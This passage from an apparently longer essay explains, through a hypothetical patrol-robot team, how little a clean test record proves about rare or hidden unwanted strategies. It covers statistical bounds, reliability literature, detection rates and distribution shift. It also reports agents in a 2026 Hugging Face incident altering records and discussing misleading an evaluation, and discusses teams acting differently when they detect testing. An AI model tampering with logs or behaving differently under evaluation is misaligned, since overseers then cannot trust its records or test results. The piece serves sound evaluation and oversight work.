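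Unlike all these searches, random testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If no gate is abandoned in 3,000 nights drawn at random from the conditions the team will face, the owners can be 95% confident that it happens on fewer than one night in 1,000. They can't state any such rate after 3,000 failed attempts by a learning intruder, because the intruder didn't choose its attempts at random. But the intruder may reach situations that random nights would almost never include, so it's worth doing both.

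The owners should also record how much computing the search used. The opponents that beat the defended Go programs took between 5% and 26% as much computing to train as the programs themselves. If the owners train an intruder with 0.1% of the computing used to train their team and it fails, they have ruled out only an intruder that takes very little computing to train.

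## How much a clean result proves

Suppose the analysts finish their work on the patrol robots' 1,000 recorded nights and write, "We characterized the team and saw no unwanted strategy." The owners will probably read this as "the team has none." To get from the analysts' sentence to the owners' reading takes at least five premises:

1. The recorded nights resemble the nights on which the team will work.
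2. The records show what actually happened.
3. An unwanted strategy would have changed something that the analysts measured or watched.
4. An analyst who saw the change would have recognized it as unwanted.
5. The robots behave the same whether or not anybody is recording them.

Even if all five premises are true, the owners' conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises imply only that the team used no unwanted strategy on those 1,000 nights. If the robots abandon a gate on one night in 5,000 on average, there is an 82% chance that they won't do it in 1,000 nights. So it makes sense to work out first what the nights prove if all the premises are true, and then how much of that still holds if one is doubtful.

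### A thousand nights without an empty gate

Let $p$ be the probability that the robots abandon a gate on a given night. If the nights are independent, the probability of seeing no abandoned gate in $n$ nights is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 1,000 nights the bound is 0.3%, or about one night a year. Whether that is good enough depends on what the compound holds. To show that the robots abandon a gate on fewer than one night in 100,000, the owners would need about 300,000 nights with no cases, which is about 820 years of recordings at one compound.

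The calculation assumes that the analysts would notice every abandoned gate. If they would notice only 70% of cases, the 0.3% limit from the 1,000 nights applies only to noticed cases, and the limit on all cases is 0.3%/0.7, or 0.43%. The limit can rise much more if the nights aren't independent. If the recordings consist of 100 stretches of ten nights, and conditions hardly vary within a stretch, the sample may be closer to 100 independent observations than 1,000, which would raise the limit to about 3%.

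The bound of 0.3% applies to all nights, but the owners may care mostly about nights when an alarm goes off. If that happens on one night in 500, the recordings contain about two such nights. The robots abandoned no gate on either night, but they could still abandon one on up to 78% of alarm nights. To make a claim about the training method, the owners have to count teams instead of nights. If they train ten teams from different seeds and all ten are sound, up to 26% of future training runs could still produce an unsound team.

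### Nights of a kind that nobody has seen

The bound applies to a behavior that someone has defined in advance. The owners also want to know about behaviors that nobody has defined, and the recordings contain some information about these too. Suppose the analysts sort the 1,000 nights into types. Most nights belong to a few common types, but six types occurred only once, such as a night when a robot got stuck in a ditch. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next night will be of a type not yet seen is

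$$\hat P_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{6}{1000} = 0.6\%,$$

where $n_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $N$ is the number of nights. Types that have occurred once are the best available guide to types that have narrowly failed to occur. If the analysts had seen every type dozens of times, they would have little reason to expect a new one.

If the estimate is right, there is a 17% chance of at least one night of a new type in a month of use, and an 89% chance in a year. Most new types will probably be as harmless as the ditch. The estimate covers all unseen types together and doesn't measure how many the owners would reject.

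The estimate is also rough because six is a small count. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.3%. The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts divide the types. If they treat a robot stuck in a ditch and a robot stuck in mud as one type, $n_1$ may fall to four and the estimate to 0.4%, even though the robots' behavior has not changed. Analysts should fix the sorting rule before they count.

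The estimate also assumes that the policies stay fixed. They change during training, which is how box surfing could appear after hundreds of millions of games without it.

### What testing cannot show about very rare failures

Engineers faced this problem earlier, when they began to use software in aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure must be at most $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. At that limit, a system fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait is still 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

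Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, get a similar result by a Bayesian route, in which the observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, a system that has run for a time $t_0$ without failure will run for a further time $t$ without failure with probability

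$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 clean nights, the next 100 nights have a 91% chance of being clean, and the next 1,000 have only a 50% chance. The formula is the same for any system. To expect another 1,000 clean nights, the owners would need some other reason to trust the robots, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that most of the confidence has to come from that reason when the requirement is strict. In one of their examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million before the test begins.

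Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini show test data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired it after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove frequent faults early, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the system less. Littlewood and Strigini also mention some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

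A repair can also add a new fault. If the owners retrain the patrol team to stop it from abandoning gates, its policies change, so the clean nights from before the retraining are no longer direct evidence about the current team. Retraining a neural network probably calls for more caution than changing a few lines of code, because the owners can't list what the retraining altered.

Unlike the aircraft engineers, the patrol owners may be able to test much faster than real time. A flight controller processes ten or more inputs per second, so a realistic test takes about as long as the flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing could show that a system meets the same $10^{-9}$ requirement if it receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. If a simulator can play a whole patrol night in a tenth of a second, the 300,000 nights that would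 take 821 years at the compound take a little over eight hours. The remaining difficulty is with the first premise. The owners would have a tight bound on how the robots behave in the simulator, but they would still need to show that the simulator contains the nights that matter.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is less pessimistic about software in general. He argues that engineers can and should quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, because otherwise they may overlook ways to reduce risk, though he thinks this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Butler and Finelli's argument is about extreme requirements, so the two positions are compatible.

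### Multiplying small numbers

A team could be safer than its members. Suppose each robot was away from its gate on 10 of the 1,000 nights, but the two guards of a gate were never away together. If robots leave independently, both guards of the north gate would be away on $0.01 \times 0.01$ of nights, or one night in 10,000. This is much lower than the 0.3% bound that the clean record supports, but it depends on the robots leaving independently.

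Butler and Finelli examine the same reasoning in software. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write versions of a program and let the versions vote, hoping they won't fail together. If failures were independent and each version failed on one input in a million, at least two of three versions would fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But the system's failure rate depends on how often versions actually fail together, and testers can only learn this by waiting for joint failures, which are as rare as the failures they wanted to avoid testing for. If one version fails once in $10^5$ hours and two versions fail together once in $10^7$ hours, a 100-year test would most likely show no joint failure. The testers would be tempted to conclude that the versions are independent and to claim a reliability hundreds of times better than the real one.

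In the best-known experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors than they would expect if the versions failed independently. There is even less reason to assume independence for the patrol robots, because they trained together and may share one policy, and because an alarm at the south gate reaches both northern robots at the same moment. So the owners can defend the 0.3% figure, but the one in 10,000 figure rests on a guess that the robots fail independently.

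### Using the policies' own probabilities

Owners who can run the policies can also estimate the rate of a failure they haven't observed, because a policy gives the probability of actions the robot didn't take. For each recorded night, the analysts can calculate the chance that the robots would have left a gate empty under that night's conditions. Suppose this chance exceeds one in 100,000 on 100 of the 1,000 nights, one in 10,000 on 10 nights, and one in 1,000 on one night. Although no gate stood empty, the analysts can average the chances and estimate the rate at about one night in 125,000, far lower than they could establish by counting empty gates.

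Each time the threshold rises tenfold, a tenth as many nights exceed it. If this pattern continues, one night in 100,000 will have a chance above 10%. Including these nights, which the recordings are too short to contain, nearly doubles the estimated rate to about one in 68,000, so roughly half of the total risk comes from nights riskier than any recorded.

The forecast is reliable only if the pattern continues. It could fail badly for a strategy with a trigger, such as a team that leaves the south gate only when a truck parks in front of it. The chance of leaving would be practically zero on every night without a truck, so the thousand values would not show what happens when one arrives. The method also needs policies that act with some randomness. If a robot always takes its most probable action, the chance for each night is 0 or 1, and the analysts can only count how often the behavior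 occurs.

### From a clean result to a belief

The bounds say how often a particular behavior occurs. The owners may prefer a more direct answer, namely the probability that their team has an unwanted strategy at all. This depends on what they believed beforehand and on the detection rate, which they can measure by planting strategies in other teams. If $p$ is the prior probability, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

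$$P(\text{strategy} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

With a detection rate of 0.7 and no false alarms, a clean result lowers a 10% prior to 0.03/0.93, or 3.2%. With a detection rate of 0.2, it lowers the prior only to 0.08/0.98, or 8.2%, so the owners learn very little from that analysis.

| Prior | Detection rate 0.2 | Detection rate 0.7 | Detection rate 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
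| 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 44% | 23% | 6.5% |

If analysts detect seven of ten planted teams, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is 35% to 93%. With a prior of 10% that a team is bad, a clean result lowers that probability to 3.2% at the measured 70% rate, and to between 0.8% and 6.7% across the interval. False alarms matter less. If the analysts wrongly accuse one clean team in ten, the 3.2% rises to 3.6%, because good teams then produce fewer clean results.

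Previous teams are the obvious source for the owners' prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no other knowledge should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Eight earlier patrol teams that all turned out sound would thus justify a 10% prior that the ninth is unsound. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, since it assumes that the new case is like the old ones. The owners also have to be sure that the eight teams really were sound. If their only evidence is that the same analysts found no problems, the prior doesn't account for problems those analysts tend to miss.

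A second analysis helps less than it seems to. If two groups of analysts each find 70% of strategies and miss strategies independently, both miss 9%, and the 3.2% probability that a strategy is present despite a clean result falls to 1%. But suppose half of all strategies are easy enough for everyone to find, and each group independently finds only 40% of the rest. Each group still finds 70% overall, but both miss 18%, and the probability falls only to 2%. If no method in use can show the hard strategies, the second group adds nothing. Littlewood and Strigini similarly explain that separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

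### When the nights in use are different

The bound of 0.3% holds for nights drawn from the same source as the recordings. If conditions change, but no kind of night becomes more than $r$ times as common as it was in the recordings, the bound becomes at most $r \times 0.3\%$. If alarms sounded on one night in 500 and will sound on one in 50 after the owners install more sensitive detectors, $r$ is 10, and the robots could abandon a gate on up to 3% of nights. If the recordings contain no snow, $r$ has no limit, and the clean record places no bound on how often the robots abandon a gate on snowy nights. The Good–Turing estimate fails in the same way.

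Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and they knew of no way to calculate the figure for one environment from the figure for another. The owners can support this premise by listing conditions that might affect the robots, such as weather, alarms, vehicles and broken radios, then counting how often each combination occurred and recording more nights where the count is low. They will leave out conditions that they don't know the robots react to.

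An intruder is a worse problem than a change of weather, because an intruder chooses the night. A strategy that appears on one random night in 100,000 may appear every time someone deliberately sounds the north alarm, so the rate on random nights no longer measures the danger. The nights also stop being independent, since an intruder who has succeeded once will do the same thing again. The owners need to know whether an intruder can create any situation that makes the robots leave a gate. Only a search for such situations, or a physical reason why none exists, would help them find out. They could, for example, add a small program that refuses any command that would leave a gate empty. They would then have to trust that program and its sensors, which are far simpler than the policies. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a description of a system and its surroundings, and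 the description can be wrong.

### Records, features and recognition

A log may be false without anyone lying. If each robot reports its own position and one robot's positioning sensor sticks, the log will show that robot at the gate while it is somewhere else. Agents can also change the record, as some did in the 2026 Hugging Face incident. The owners can support the premise that the log is accurate by storing it where the robots can't write and comparing it with a separate source, such as fixed cameras at the gates. Even if the cameras agree with the log on 100 nights drawn at random from the 1,000, the log could still be wrong on up to about 28 of the others, at 95% confidence.

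The analysis also has to be able to reveal the strategy. The best test is to plant strategies at the frequency that worries the owners, because a few bad nights can go unnoticed among many normal ones. It helps to have someone watch a random sample of whole nights without using any features, and to keep the raw recordings so that analysts can compute better features for old nights later.

Finally, the analyst might see the strategy and not recognize it as a problem. Four robots at the north gate can look like good teamwork, and a language model that reads the robots' messages may accept the explanation in them. The owners can reduce this risk by writing down beforehand which outcomes they would reject, in terms that don't require anyone to judge a motive. For example, they could list "a gate stands empty for more than ten minutes" rather than "the robots neglect their duty", which is open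 to argument. They can also ask the analysts to report every night they couldn't explain, even if it seems harmless. The list can cover only outcomes that someone has thought of, so the owners will probably have the least support for the premise that an analyst would recognize a bad strategy.

### When a team can tell that it is being tested

A policy picks actions based on what the agent has observed, so a robot can behave differently in a test, even without any intention to deceive, only if it observes something different. If the camera crew's van stood by the north gate throughout the recordings, the robots may have stayed near it for reasons unrelated to the crew's purpose.

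The owners can measure this problem by training a classifier to tell recordings of the test from recordings of ordinary use, with equal numbers of each. If the best possible classifier is right with probability $(1+\delta)/2$, then the rate of any event, including an abandoned gate, is at most $\delta$ higher in use than in the test. If that classifier does no better than chance, $\delta$ is 0 and the test bound of 0.3% carries over to ordinary use. If it is right 55% of the time, $\delta$ is 10 percentage points, so the robots could be abandoning a gate on as many as 10.3% of nights in use.

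This worst case assumes that the robots misbehave on exactly the nights that look unlike the test. To keep the total below 0.5% even then, the owners would have to show that no classifier can tell the two sets of nights apart with more than about 50.1% accuracy, and measuring accuracy that precisely takes around a million nights. A weak classifier would also make the two sets look more alike than they are.

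Language-model agents have more evidence that they are in an evaluation, since the wording of their instructions can reveal it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' messages about misleading the evaluation were common enough to fill two categories of the investigators' codebook. This is strong evidence that such agents can reason about the test they are in and act on that reasoning. It's weaker evidence that they would have behaved better or worse outside one, because nobody has observed the same 1,200 agents doing the same work without an evaluation. To find out, an analyst has to create pairs of episodes that differ only in one cue, such as the word "evaluation" in the instructions, and compare how the team behaves. If the behavior doesn't change, that cue didn't matter, but the agents may have noticed other cues present in both versions.

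The easiest way to guard against robots behaving differently during tests is to make the tests look like ordinary work. The owners can stage intruders on ordinary nights without changing anything else, use the same recording equipment all year, and keep counting abandoned gates after the robots enter service. If the record from ordinary use is clean, the owners don't have to show that the robots weren't behaving differently for a test.

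### What the US military asks of autonomous weapons

If the patrol robots carried weapons and could choose targets without an operator, the US military would have to test them under Directive 3000.09, which calls for most of this. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, including "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". After a software change, testers have to check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states, and they may have to test the behavior in each. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no failure rate, number of trials or detection rate, although it makes one senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. This version may no longer be in force. In June 2026 the White House's *National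 Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, which was still pending in late July according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write some of the directive's testing protocols into law and require the department to share details of its safety tests with Congress.

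### What a report on a team can say

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "We found no evidence of an unwanted strategy" is a poor sentence for the patrol report, because it would be true even if the analysts had never opened the recordings. "The team is safe" claims more than they could have established. Explicit claims about the patrol team might read as follows.

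- On scope: "We analyzed one team, trained from one seed, on 1,000 nights over nearly three years. It snowed on none of them, so we have no evidence about snow, or about other teams trained by the same method."
- On the strategy the owners feared: "We saw no night on which a gate stood empty for more than ten minutes. If future nights are like the recorded ones, and we notice 70% of such cases, it happens on fewer than 0.43% of nights, with 95% confidence."
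- On alarms: "An alarm sounded on only two of the nights, so we can't say what the robots usually do when one sounds."
- On what the analysis can find: "Analysts who used the same methods without knowing the answer found a planted strategy in 7 of 10 teams and wrongly accused 1 of 10 clean teams. We planted only strategies that we could think of, so our detection rate for others is probably lower."
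- On belief: "Before the analysis we put the chance of an unwanted strategy at 10%, because eight earlier teams were sound. We now put it at about 4%, and at 7% if our detection rate is at the low end of its interval."
- On the unknown: "Six types of night occurred once each. We expect roughly one night in 170 to be of a type that we haven't seen, and we don't know whether the robots will handle it well."
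- On intruders: "For a week we trained a simulated intruder against the team, and it never got in. This doesn't give a failure rate, and an intruder with more time or computing might succeed."
- On the records: "We compared the robots' logs with the gate cameras on 100 random nights and found no differences. We did not check the other 900."
- On how long the findings last: "If anyone retrains the robots, changes the alarms or moves the team to another compound, the count of clean nights starts again at zero."
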